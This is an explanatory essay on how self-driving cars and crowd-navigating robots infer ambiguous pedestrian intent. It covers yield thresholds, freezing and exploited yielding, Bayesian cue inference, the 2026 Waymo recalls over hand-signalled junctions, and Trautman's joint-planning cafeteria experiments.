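# How robots and vehicles read ambiguous human intent without freezing or bullying

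## The basic problem of sharing space with people

Robots and driverless vehicles increasingly share streets, pavements and corridors with people, and to get anywhere they have to act before they know what those people will do. Most of the work on this problem by roboticists, traffic psychologists and game theorists concerns two failures: being so cautious that the machine stops and blocks the way, and being so bold that it forces people aside.

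### A person at the kerb

A woman stands at the kerb of a residential street with no marked crossing as a driverless taxi approaches with one passenger on board. She may be about to cross, or she may be waiting for a bus, and the taxi's software has a second or two to decide whether to slow down.

A person's *intent* is whatever they are about to do or want done, and a machine can only infer it from evidence. Some roboticists use the word more narrowly. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) uses it to mean the path a person would plan if nothing stood in the way. A *cue* is anything observable that bears on a person's intent. To *yield* is to slow or stop so that the other party goes first. A *principal* is someone the machine acts for, which here means the taxi's passenger and the company that runs it. The woman is a *bystander*, someone the taxi affects but does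 not work for.

Road users give many cues about what they intend, but many of these cues are ambiguous. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), a review of studies of road behaviour, lists a change of walking speed, a foot placed on the street and a glance at the car as ways pedestrians show that they want to cross. It also lists flashing headlights both as a way for drivers to claim the right to go first and as a way to offer it to someone else. The meaning of a cue also depends on local habit. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how people in his part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, step partly into the road and expect the second approaching car, not the first, to let them cross. A vehicle that took every foot on the road as a sign of crossing now would brake for people who had planned to let it pass. Brooks also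 mentions people who stand where someone about to cross would stand but are just chatting, or are a parent and child waiting for the school bus, and he asks how long a driverless car should wait.

Markkula and colleagues define a *space-sharing conflict* as a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. The definition deliberately depends on the observer. Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian walking towards the road with her eyes on her phone. The conflict is obvious to the driver. The pedestrian has not noticed the car and perceives no conflict, while someone across the street, who thinks the pedestrian has seen the car and will stop, perceives only a possible one. The driver has to act on what the driver can see, even if a better-informed observer would know there was nothing to worry about.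 For the driver, the conflict ends when the driver learns more or when somebody moves differently.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

Suppose that waiting delays the taxi by 4 seconds, whatever the woman does. Driving on causes no delay or harm if she stays where she is. If she steps out, it causes fright, injury or worse, which we treat as equivalent to *h* seconds of delay. If the probability that she steps out is *p*, the harm from driving on is equivalent to *p* × *h* seconds of delay on average. The taxi should therefore drive on only when *p* × *h* is less than 4, or when *p* is below 4/*h*.

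With *h* = 1,000, the taxi drives on only if it puts the chance that a person will cross below a threshold of 0.4%. It can rarely be that sure about someone standing at a kerb, so it nearly always waits. With *h* = 20, the threshold is 20%, and the taxi drives past anyone it rates as less than 20% likely to cross. Some of those people do cross, and the taxi cuts in front of them.

Suppose a self-driving taxi meets 1,000 people at kerbs. Of these, 600 have their backs to the road and a 2% chance of crossing, 300 face the road and have a 10% chance, and 100 have a foot on the road and a 60% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 102 people cross: 12 with their backs to the road, 30 facing it and 60 with a foot already on it.

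| Cost of pressing on when the person crosses (*h*) | The taxi goes if the probability is below | People cut off | Waits for people who never cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 0.4% | 0 | 898 |
| 100 seconds | 4% | 12 | 310 |
| 20 seconds | 20% | 42 | 40 |
| 5 seconds | 80% | 102 | 0 |

At *h* = 1,000 the taxi cuts nobody off, but it spends a total of about an hour waiting for people who were never going to cross. At *h* = 5 it wastes no time but cuts off everyone who steps out. Changing *h* reduces one failure only by increasing the other.

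Better information can reduce both the number of people cut off and the number of needless waits. Suppose the taxi could read the gaze and posture of the 300 people facing the road well enough to tell the 30 who will cross from the 270 who will not. With the threshold at either 4% or 20%, it would cut off 12 people and wait needlessly for 40. Before, it cut off that few people only at the 4% threshold, and had that few needless waits only at the 20% threshold.

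The right value of *h* is much less clear than the arithmetic makes it look. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, also measure outcomes in seconds, and their figures span several orders of magnitude. They programmed a small driverless vehicle to treat a clash with a pedestrian as a loss of 100 seconds, and had 27 people cross in front of it 20 times each. The pedestrians behaved as if a clash were a loss of only 3 seconds. For a real collision, Soni and Fox would expect people to give a figure in the millions. Under the rule above, a loss of 100 seconds gives a threshold of 4%, and a loss of a million seconds gives four chances in a million. A loss of 3 seconds is less than the time lost by waiting, so a taxi using that figure would never wait.

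The 3 seconds should not be read as the time people would give up to avoid being run over, because the vehicle could go no faster than 0.2 metres per second, a safety passenger could cut its power at any moment, and the model counts an uncomfortably close pass as a clash along with actual contact. The spread does suggest that *h* depends heavily on speed and distance, both of which a vehicle can partly control. Slowing early makes any contact less harmful and gives the taxi time to pick up more cues. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that explicitly weighs the value of learning more about where pedestrians are heading against the value of making progress.

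Slowing down also changes what the woman does, but the simple rule doesn't account for this because it treats *p* as fixed. If the taxi slows, she may take this as an offer and step out, and if it speeds up, she may stay where she is. Camara and colleagues point out that pedestrians, unlike static obstacles, are active agents, and that a vehicle must include its own future actions in its forecast of theirs to manage an encounter. In 2020, they judged that such models were still at an early stage.

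The rule also adds together losses that fall on different people. The passenger and whoever is stuck behind the taxi lose the 4 seconds, while the woman at the kerb bears most of *h*. A taxi that counted only its principal's losses would set *h* low and yield less often.

An AI assistant with an unclear request is in much the same position. Asking a question always takes a little of its principal's time, but a wrong guess may be much worse. An assistant that asks every time is of little use, but if it never asks, it will eventually do something nobody wanted, perhaps to a bystander who had no part in the request.

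### Two reasons for getting stuck

*Freezing* happens when a machine stops or stalls because every action it considers looks too risky. The term comes from work on robots in crowds. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a planner that, once its surroundings become complex enough, rates every path forward as unsafe and halts or makes needless detours, although a workable path usually exists. (Uncertainty is the obvious suspect, but Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of each person taken separately.)

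This problem can arise without a crowd. Sun and colleagues count a car that creeps across a junction as a milder case, and they trace both overcautious and overaggressive movement to misjudging how willing a person is to make room. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot expects her to make no room, it swerves unnecessarily. If it expects her to behave as she did in the open room, it predicts that she will dash for the gap and plans to dash too. Sun and colleagues call the example anecdotal, but it shows why a general setting for boldness is a poor remedy, since misjudging the person can make the robot either too cautious or too aggressive.

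*Exploited yielding* can look identical to freezing from the pavement, with a vehicle standing still while people stream past. But here the vehicle is stuck because people have learned that it always gives way, so they go first every time. Soni and Fox also call this the "Freezing Robot Problem", which is understandable, since the vehicle makes no progress in either case. The two should still be kept apart because they need different remedies.

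The threshold rule shows why. A taxi that freezes from uncertainty might wait because it estimates a 2% chance that the woman will cross and cannot rule it out. More accurate inference would let it go. In exploited yielding, the chance is close to 100% because she knows the taxi will stop. The taxi's forecast is correct and, for any *h* much above 4, so is its decision to wait, but it makes no progress. Better sensors would only make that forecast more certain. To get its turn, the taxi must sometimes go, so that people no longer expect it to always yield.

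Brooks expects this to be a serious problem. He imagines people teasing driverless cars by pretending to step off the kerb, which they do not try with human drivers because "there will soon be repercussions". He thinks a car at a busy crossing near his home could be stuck for hours. These are forecasts, and the evidence on whether people take advantage of automated vehicles is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, cites an online survey by Zhao and colleagues of 493 people in Australia. The respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and saw less risk in doing so.

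*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) uses records of actual movement to compare how pedestrians dealt with automated and human-driven vehicles. When both parties were moving slowly, the automated vehicle yielded in 62.2% of encounters, as one would expect of a cautious design. Yet pedestrians gave way more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones. The paper suggests that this was because people were unfamiliar with the automated vehicles or unsure how they would respond.

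I think these results are compatible. A survey measures what people say they would do, and safety-critical encounters are an unusual sample of street life. More importantly, people have to learn that they can exploit a vehicle's yielding. If pedestrians hold back because they do not yet know what a driverless car will do, their caution may well fade as they find out. The encounter data are therefore somewhat reassuring about how people treat these vehicles now, but they are little evidence of how people will treat a vehicle they have watched give way every morning for a year.

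### Stand-offs, assertiveness and bullying

Caution on both sides produces a different kind of blockage. The taxi stops for the woman, who has seen it coming and is waiting for it to pass. When each waits for the other and neither moves, they are in *deadlock*. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, describe a case at a crosswalk. A pedestrian with the right of way sets off just as a car begins to turn across her path, and both stop when they notice each other. Although neither has done anything unreasonable, they remain stuck until she walks round the back of the car.

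In *livelock*, both parties keep moving or adjusting but neither gets past, as when two people in a corridor dodge to the same side, then both dodge back. This can also happen between two robots. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two warehouse robots that need the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and retreats to let the other in, and if both keep doing this, neither reaches the shelf.

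Somebody has to go first, so a machine needs some capacity for *assertive behaviour*, which means taking its turn or claiming space without waiting for certainty that the other party will give way. *Bullying* is pressing on so that another person must give way to avoid harm, even though that person had an equal or better claim. The movement may be the same in both cases. Sarkar and colleagues make a similar distinction in classifying traffic manoeuvres. They call a driver who sets off with unusually hard acceleration "assertive" if the driver has the right of way and "aggressive" if not, so a speed trace alone would not separate the two.

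Right of way settles many cases, but not the one at the kerb. Brooks writes that the streets around his home have few marked crossings and that people there regard cars and pedestrians as equals. A taxi that keeps a steady pace while the woman is still standing on the pavement is taking its turn. But if she is already in the road and has to jump back, the taxi has bullied her, even though its software had put the chance of her crossing at only 10%. Many of the 42 people cut off at the 20% threshold would have the same complaint.

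### Ways out

Researchers have tried six main ways of escaping the trade-off. Better inference extracts more information from the available cues, so that fewer people fall into the doubtful middle range where any threshold does badly. Joint prediction forecasts the movements of person and machine together, because each is expected to make some room for the other. Breaking symmetry gives two equally placed parties a way to settle who goes first. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) observes that people do this at a doorway when one of them changes speed just enough to let the other through. Anticipating reactions means choosing an action partly for the response it will draw, as players do in the game of Chicken, where each would rather the other swerved. Signalling shows people what the machine is going to do, either by *implicit communication*,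 such as braking early enough for them to notice, or through an *external human-machine interface* (eHMI), which uses lights, symbols, text or sound. Asking means referring doubtful cases to a person, for instance through *remote assistance*, in which staff at a distance answer a vehicle's questions about how to proceed.

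## How machines infer what a person means to do

Machines usually infer intent by working backwards from a person's movements. For the woman at the kerb, a taxi's software calculates how likely her last few movements would be if she were about to cross, and how likely they would be if she were waiting for a bus. It then compares the two to estimate the probability that she will cross.

### From cues to goals

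The calculation starts with a list of candidate goals. For the woman at the kerb, two will do: she will cross, or she will stay. Each goal has a *prior*, the probability that the software gives it before taking account of anything she does. A model then supplies the *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of seeing a particular cue from someone with each goal. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 100%:

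P(goal | cue) = P(cue | goal) × P(goal) ÷ [sum of P(cue | goal) × P(goal) over all goals]

Suppose the prior for crossing is 50%. The woman takes a step towards the kerb, which has a likelihood of 0.6 if she is going to cross and 0.3 if she is going to stay. Multiplying each likelihood by its 50% prior gives 0.30 and 0.15, so the probability that she will cross rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%. She then glances at the car, which has a likelihood of 0.5 if she is going to cross and 0.4 if she is going to stay. The 67% becomes the new prior, and the same calculation gives 71%.

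Each cue multiplies the odds of crossing by its likelihood ratio, which is how often people who cross show the cue divided by how often people who stay show it. The step doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. The glance multiplies them by only 1.25, to 2.5:1, because people who stay glance at cars nearly as often as people who cross.

The prior, the probability the machine starts from, matters as much as the cues. About 10% of the 1,000 people at kerbs in the earlier example crossed. Starting from 10%, the same step and glance raise the probability to only 22%. A taxi that waits when the probability reaches 40% would wait for the woman if it started from 50% but drive past her if it started from 10%.

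Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two cues are independent once her goal is fixed, which is doubtful here. Many people look up when they step forward, whatever they intend, so the software may count the same evidence twice and produce an overconfident estimate. A more careful model would use the likelihood of a glance from someone who has just stepped forward.

Designers can get the goals and priors from several sources. Camara and colleagues describe a model by Ziebart and others that learns from observed paths how often people head for each destination. Where there are no earlier paths, it relies on features of the surroundings, such as doors and chairs. Another method in their review automatically picks likely goals from a map labelled with what each area is. On a street, a predictor can use the distance to the kerb and to the traffic light.

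Even the direction someone is walking can be a misleading sign of where they are going. Camara and colleagues point out that people rarely turn on the spot and then walk straight to their goal. They set off in the direction they are already facing and turn gradually, so their first few steps may point well away from the goal. A predictor that extends those steps in a straight line will often choose the wrong goal, but one that models a curved path can account for the turn.

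### The noisily rational model

The likelihoods in the example were simply given. To calculate them, many roboticists assume that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals but do not always choose the best one. In this *noisily rational* model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ [sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions]

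The value of an action includes whatever the designers think the person cares about, such as time, effort and safety. The parameter β (beta) sets how consistently the person picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, so the machine can't infer intent from movement. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best action.

In the worked example, the woman steps forward 60% of the time if she means to cross and 30% of the time if she means to stay. If her only other option is to stand still and β is about 0.4, then stepping forward is worth 1 unit more than standing still when she means to cross and about 2.1 units less when she means to stay. If β doubles and these values stay the same, the likelihoods become 69% and 16%, and a single step raises the probability that she means to cross from 50% to 82% instead of 67%. A higher β represents a person who chooses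 the more valuable action more consistently, so the same step is stronger evidence of what she means to do.

The values usually have to come from data too. In Ziebart's model, the cost of a path is a weighted sum of features of the surroundings, such as obstacles. The weights come from *inverse optimal control*, which infers what people care about from the routes they take. As a person walks, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible destination. Camara and colleagues also describe an extension by Kitani and others for noisy observations, in which the walker knows her position but the camera measures it only approximately.

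The exponential form assigns extremely low probability to serious mistakes, which is a safety problem. At β = 1, an action worth 10 units less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely. A model that assumes the woman knows about the car will therefore give almost no chance to her stepping in front of it. But people do step in front of moving cars, often because they have not seen them. The woman looking at her phone is acting sensibly on a false belief, and no single β describes her well, because a value low enough to allow for the dangerous step would also make her ordinary movements look random. The model needs to include a separate possibility that she has not noticed the car.

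### When someone stops fitting the model

Bayes' rule always divides all of the probability among the goals on the list, even if the person's real goal is missing. If the woman is walking round a parked van to reach its driver's door, neither "cross" nor "stay" describes her plan, but the software may still end up giving one of them a high probability.

In 2018 Jaime Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot keeps updating its estimate of β, which they treated as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behavior. While the person moves as predicted, β stays high and the forecast is narrow. When the person does something the model rated unlikely, β falls and the forecast spreads over a wider area, even if the robot cannot tell what has changed. In their main example,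 a person walks around a spill that the robot has no information about. A robot with a fixed, confident forecast predicts that the person will walk straight on, and may plan a path that gets in the way of the detour. A robot that updates β becomes less confident as the person turns aside, and leaves more room. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter flying around a walking person.

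A simplified example shows how quickly a robot can adjust its confidence in its predictions. Suppose a person can go straight on, veer left or veer right. A confident version of the model gives these options probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and an unconfident version gives each a third. The robot first gives the two versions equal weight, so it puts the chance of a veer to the left at 19%. The person then veers right. This was nearly seven times as likely under the unconfident version, so the weight on the confident one drops from 50% to 13%. The robot now puts the chance of a veer to the left on the next step at 30%. If the person then takes two steps straight ahead, the weight on the confident version rises back to just over half.

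A wider forecast makes the robot more cautious. Fewer paths count as safe enough, and with several people nearby the robot may freeze. Some of this caution will be unnecessary, since a person may depart from the model in a harmless way, such as stopping to read a sign. Confidence in the model also falls only after the person does something surprising, so the forecast is still narrow when the first surprising step happens. The robot therefore still needs enough distance or braking power to handle that step safely.

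I think the tradeoff is usually good because the robot is cautious only temporarily, and only around the person who is behaving unexpectedly. A fixed low β would make the robot keep its distance from everybody.

### Which cues help

*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (Dina AlAdawy and colleagues, 2019) concluded that pedestrians usually cannot make eye contact with drivers before crossing, though people often say they do. In typical light, more than 90% of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. Most pedestrians start to cross when the car is still further away than that, so they must be judging its movement.

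Deliberate signals are rare as well. Yee Mun Lee, Ruth Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in three European countries for their 2021 paper *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Drivers seldom honked or flashed their headlights, and drivers and pedestrians made few hand gestures, so a machine can't depend on such signals to infer what someone means to do.

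A rare gesture can still be strong evidence when it occurs. If 2% of people who are about to cross raise a hand, compared with 0.1% of those who are not, a raised hand multiplies the odds of crossing by 20. But its absence reduces those odds by only about 2%, so in nearly every encounter the software has to rely on other evidence.

Pedestrians look at an approaching car far more often than they make eye contact with its driver, since eye contact requires the driver to look back. *Agreeing to Cross*, a 2017 paper by Amir Rasouli, Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos, reported that pedestrians looked at approaching traffic in more than 90% of crossings at crosswalks without signals. Using Bayes' rule to estimate whether someone who looks will cross also requires knowing how often people look when they are not going to cross. If that were 80%, looking would raise a 10% chance of crossing to only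 11%, and not looking would lower it to 5%.

Someone who has not looked may be less likely to cross, but if she does step out, she is less likely to stop or jump back. In the threshold rule, *p* has fallen but *h* has risen, so the taxi may have more reason to slow down than before. A predictor that reports only the chance of crossing therefore leaves out useful information that gaze provides.

Vehicles usually have to infer what a pedestrian means to do from her movement and surroundings: how fast she is walking, whether she slows near the kerb, which way she is turning, and whether there is a bus stop behind her. These cues are nearly always available, and a vehicle can measure many of them from further away than it can read a face. But they are least informative when she has stopped at the edge of the road, which is when the vehicle most needs them.

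### Hesitation and changes of mind

Many predictors don't use an explicit list of goals. Instead, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians directly estimates a person's path or probability of crossing. Camara and colleagues describe one such system that uses cameras on the vehicle and at the junction to predict paths up to 5 seconds ahead. In 2020 they judged that machine learning worked less well for prediction than for detecting and recognising pedestrians, partly because there was less labelled training data for prediction.

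The accuracy of these systems is easy to overrate. In the example of 1,000 people at kerbs, 898 never cross. A predictor that always predicted staying would be right 89.8% of the time but useless. One that predicted crossing only for people with a foot on the road would find 60 of the 102 who cross and raise 40 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 91.8%, only two points higher.

A model's measured accuracy at predicting what people will do depends partly on which people the test includes. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, by Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2021), compared models that used about half a second of video to predict whether a pedestrian would cross one to two seconds later. On one set of street videos, the researchers' own model was right 85% of the time when the test included the many passers-by who were never going to cross. It was right 58% of the time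 when the test included only people who crossed or seemed about to. Those scores are five years old and don't show how well the best current models perform, but interpreting any newer accuracy figure still requires knowing how many people in the test had unclear intentions.

People also change their minds, but the basic form of Bayes' rule assumes that a person's goal stays the same while the evidence builds up. Suppose the woman has stood still for so long that the software puts her chance of crossing at 1%. She then decides to cross, and each step she takes doubles the odds. The probability rises above 50% only after seven steps, by which time she may be in the road.

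Designers can deal with this by allowing for a change of mind before each new cue. If the chance of a change is 5% in either direction, the woman's first step raises the probability that she will cross from 1% to 11%, and her fourth raises it past 50%. But the same allowance prevents the software from ever ruling out that she will cross. If she gives an endless series of cues that each halve the odds of crossing, the probability still never falls below about 5%, so a taxi with a threshold of 4% would wait for her indefinitely.

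A sensible model of people can leave a taxi frozen when the person it is watching has not yet decided what to do. Watching her longer will not help, because there is no decision yet to detect. The taxi can reduce the harm by passing slowly and leaving room, or it can prompt her to show what she wants, for example by edging forward.

### Commands given by hand

An officer directing traffic at a junction is one of the harder cases for a self-driving car, even though the officer's gestures are meant to tell drivers what to do. The software has to infer what the officer wants the car to do, which may contradict the traffic lights and road markings it normally obeys.

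On 19 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where people direct traffic by hand. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the agency's notice, describes the fault at junctions. A car might stop at an officer's signal but then enter the junction without permission. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the junction recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

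Waymo fixed the fault with a software update that it completed on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. The fault affected software older than a version dated 17 September, so it had presumably been installing the new version across its fleet since then.

Press reports differ on the number of vehicles. 界面 reports that the regulator's notice lists 4,488, with both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the same number and takes it to be the company's entire driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that gave 3,871. That figure was probably carried over from an earlier recall that covered only fifth-generation systems, since the same number appears in NHTSA's June letter about that recall, *Software May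 Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), so 4,488 is the one to use.

Bayes' rule suggests that a car should keep its estimate of what an officer wants when a passing vehicle blocks its view. Suppose the car is 95% sure that the officer wants it to stay where it is, and a bus then passes between them. The bus is about as likely to pass whether the officer wants the car to stay or go, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the car should remain about 95% sure. Software that relied only on the gestures it could currently see would drop the command once the bus hid the officer. That would fit the reported fault, though other errors could produce the same behaviour.

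A self-driving car should treat an officer's stop command as lasting until someone with authority cancels it. The longer the car waits, the more likely it is that the officer has waved it on and the car missed the signal, so its confidence that the command still applies should fall slowly. But this is a poor reason to enter the junction, because waiting for a new signal takes a few seconds, while a wrong guess could put the car in the path of traffic that the officer has just released.

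Besides interpreting a gesture, a car must judge whether the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a highway where the car may not go. If the software is 95% sure that a wave means "go" and, separately, 90% sure that the person waving has authority, it can be only about 86% sure that it has a valid instruction to go. If it goes, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that it is running a red light without a valid instruction. The car could refer the question to remote staff, but an officer in the middle of a busy junction expects the car to respond within seconds.

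Some commands involve no gesture. Hogan describes the rolling roadblock, in which a California Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The first time Hogan met one, he was confused but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that the officer probably didn't want to be passed. A Waymo car in the same position tried to get past, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Drivers may reasonably overtake an ordinary slow car that is weaving between lanes when there is room, but a police officer who drives that way with the lights on is telling everyone to stay back. A system that predicted only the patrol car's path could get it exactly right and still miss the command.

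## Why a cautious robot freezes in a crowd

A robot can usually leave extra room for one unpredictable person and still go round them. With a dozen people about, the extra room may take up the whole floor. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. They attributed it to forecasting each person's path separately, as if nobody would react to the robot.

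### Forecasts that fill a corridor

Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. Each is 1 metre from a side wall, so they are 2 metres apart. The robot's software forecasts each person's path separately and allows for sideways drift of up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction. One second ahead, each person could be anywhere in a band 1 metre wide, which leaves 1 metre clear between the bands. Two seconds ahead, each band is 2 metres wide. The bands now meet in the middle and reach both walls, so no part of the corridor is certain to be free.

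Accepting a small risk doesn't help much. Suppose each person is equally likely to be anywhere in their band after two seconds, and the robot is half a metre wide. Even if people had no width, a robot in the middle of the corridor would have a 23% chance of being in somebody's way, and no other position is safer. That is well above the 4% limit for the taxi in the earlier example, where a clash counted as a loss of 100 seconds.

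Waiting doesn't help either while people keep coming. Each new forecast starts from where people are now and grows less certain further ahead, so the floor two seconds from now looks as full as before. Trautman describes this effect in a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that combines a model of movement with measurements. There are no measurements of the future to correct the forecast, so its uncertainty grows with every step.

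### Why more accurate forecasts do not solve it

One remedy is to narrow the bands. Noel Du Toit and Joel Burdick kept each forecast's uncertainty to about the size of the sensor error, reasoning that the robot would soon measure again and replan. This would let the robot drive through the 2-metre gap in the corridor, and Trautman accepts that it works in sparse crowds.

But suppose four people are walking abreast down the same corridor, and the robot can predict each person's path exactly. If they are half a metre wide with half-metre gaps between them, the robot cannot fit through with any margin. In practice, two of them would probably move apart a little to let the robot through. A forecast that doesn't account for the robot's effect on people leaves this out, even if it is accurate about everything else.

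Trautman gives a more general argument. Suppose a robot penalizes paths for their length and any collisions, and everyone else's path is fixed in advance. As more people enter the same area, leaving less free space, the penalty for even the best path rises without limit. Uncertainty about where people will go can only raise it further, because each person could be anywhere in a larger area. So even with a perfect forecast, the robot freezes in a dense enough crowd.

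The argument uses "perfect" narrowly, to mean a forecast of one fixed set of paths, whatever the robot does. But someone who would step aside if the robot kept coming, and walk straight on if it waited, has no single path to forecast. I think the argument is right about separate forecasts. It shows that prediction has to include the effect of the robot's own movement, not that better prediction is useless.

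### Planning on people making room

The software could forecast how people would respond to each path the robot might take. Trautman rejected a version in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, because it assumes the robot can fully control the crowd. Such a robot would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. Trautman and Krause's alternative, *interacting Gaussian processes*, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts all the paths together.

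A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Given where someone has walked so far, it provides a most likely path and a range of other smooth paths around it. The method starts with a separate distribution for each person and for the robot, then multiplies them all by an interaction term, ψ (psi):

p(all paths | observations) = (1 ÷ Z) × ψ × p(f_R | z_R) × p(f_1 | z_1) × … × p(f_n | z_n)

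ψ = product, over every pair i and j and every future time step τ, of [1 − α × exp(−d_ij(τ)² ÷ 2h²)]

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the paths of the *n* people, and each z is the record of where that person or the robot has been. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distance between i and j at time τ is d_ij(τ). The parameter α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the term penalises closeness, and *h* is a safety margin, unrelated to the *h* in the threshold rule. (Trautman's equation omits the square on the distance, but the caption to the graph of the function includes it.)

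With α = 0.99 and a margin of half a metre, the term multiplies the joint probability of two paths by 0.01 if they meet at the same point at the same time, by 0.40 if they are half a metre apart, by 0.87 at 1 metre, and by 0.99 at 1.5 metres. It therefore nearly rules out collisions and has almost no effect on people who are well apart.

In the corridor with two people, the robot had a 23% chance of being in somebody's way if it kept to the middle. If, for simplicity, ψ is 0.01 for every combination of paths with a clash and 1 for every other combination, the chance of a clash falls to 0.3%, and the robot can go. This improvement comes entirely from the assumption that both people will avoid the robot, not from any new information about them.

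The software looks for the combination of paths with the highest joint probability. It moves the robot one step along its path in that combination, measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation. A combination is more probable if everyone stays near their preferred path and nobody gets too close to anybody else. With four people abreast, a combination in which two of them each move over slightly can therefore be more probable than one in which the robot makes a long detour.

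Trautman first tested joint planning on a video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten tests, the software had to get through the crowd between the same two points as a real pedestrian. The joint planner's paths were on average 2% shorter than the pedestrians' paths, while a planner with separate forecasts took paths that were 6% longer. The people in the video had already made room for the real pedestrians, so the tests showed only that the joint planner could anticipate the openings, not whether people would make room for a robot.

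### The cafeteria experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues reported 488 runs with a real robot in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to cross 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain at lunchtime. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, so the trip took at least 20 seconds. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot, but they had no instructions. The crowd at times reached one person per square metre, roughly shoulder to shoulder.

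The team compared two joint planners with three other ways of driving the robot. One joint planner assumed a single known destination for each person. The other allowed for several possible destinations, which the team learned from where customers tended to linger. The planner with separate forecasts also allowed for several destinations, but not for people reacting to the robot. A simpler reactive planner only drove straight ahead, and slowed or stopped when a collision looked too likely. Finally, six people took turns driving the robot by remote control.

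A run counted as unsafe if the person monitoring the robot had to stop it. The monitor was supposed to do this when the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. "Unsafe" therefore means that a collision looked likely, not that one happened.

| How the robot was driven | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
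| Separate forecasts | 126 | 80 (63%) | 63% |
| Joint planner, one destination each | 89 | 25 (28%) | 42% |
| Joint planner, several destinations | 108 | 21 (19%) | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | 0 | – |
| Human driver | 85 | 0 | – |

Trautman and colleagues concluded that the planner with separate forecasts was unsafe more than three times as often as the better joint planner. But the planner with separate forecasts also faced denser crowds, with nearly half of its runs in the four densest of the eight density groups in their chart, compared with about a fifth of the joint planner's. The last column of the table gives estimates of how each joint planner would have done with the same mix of densities as the planner with separate forecasts. This adjustment reduces the gap to about twofold. The estimate is rough because the better joint planner made only five runs in the two densest groups,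 but a twofold difference is still large.

The counts themselves also call for some caution. Trautman monitored every run and had to judge when to stop each planner, including Trautman's own. Trautman also walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it. Having the same monitor for every planner makes the comparison fairer, but the runs show little about how people would treat a robot on its own.

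The planner with separate forecasts found no safe way through the middle, so it crept along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough. It rarely failed by standing still. The reactive planner was never unsafe, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out.

At most crowd densities, the better joint planner was nearly as quick as the human drivers. The planner with separate forecasts was also reasonably quick when it finished a run, but it mostly finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening, so comparing finishing times alone would have hidden most of its failures.

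According to the paper's summary, the better joint planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre. This can only refer to speed, because all five of the planner's runs in the two densest groups ended in an emergency stop. The human drivers never needed one, although they found crowds denser than 0.8 people per square metre extremely difficult.

### When people do not make room

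People have to notice a robot before they can cooperate with it. The first robot Trautman and colleagues used in the cafeteria carried a laptop and a camera about 3 feet up, and customers hardly noticed it once the crowd was denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team had to give it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The interaction term can't represent whether someone has noticed the robot, so it predicts the same avoidance from a person looking at a phone as from a person looking at the robot.

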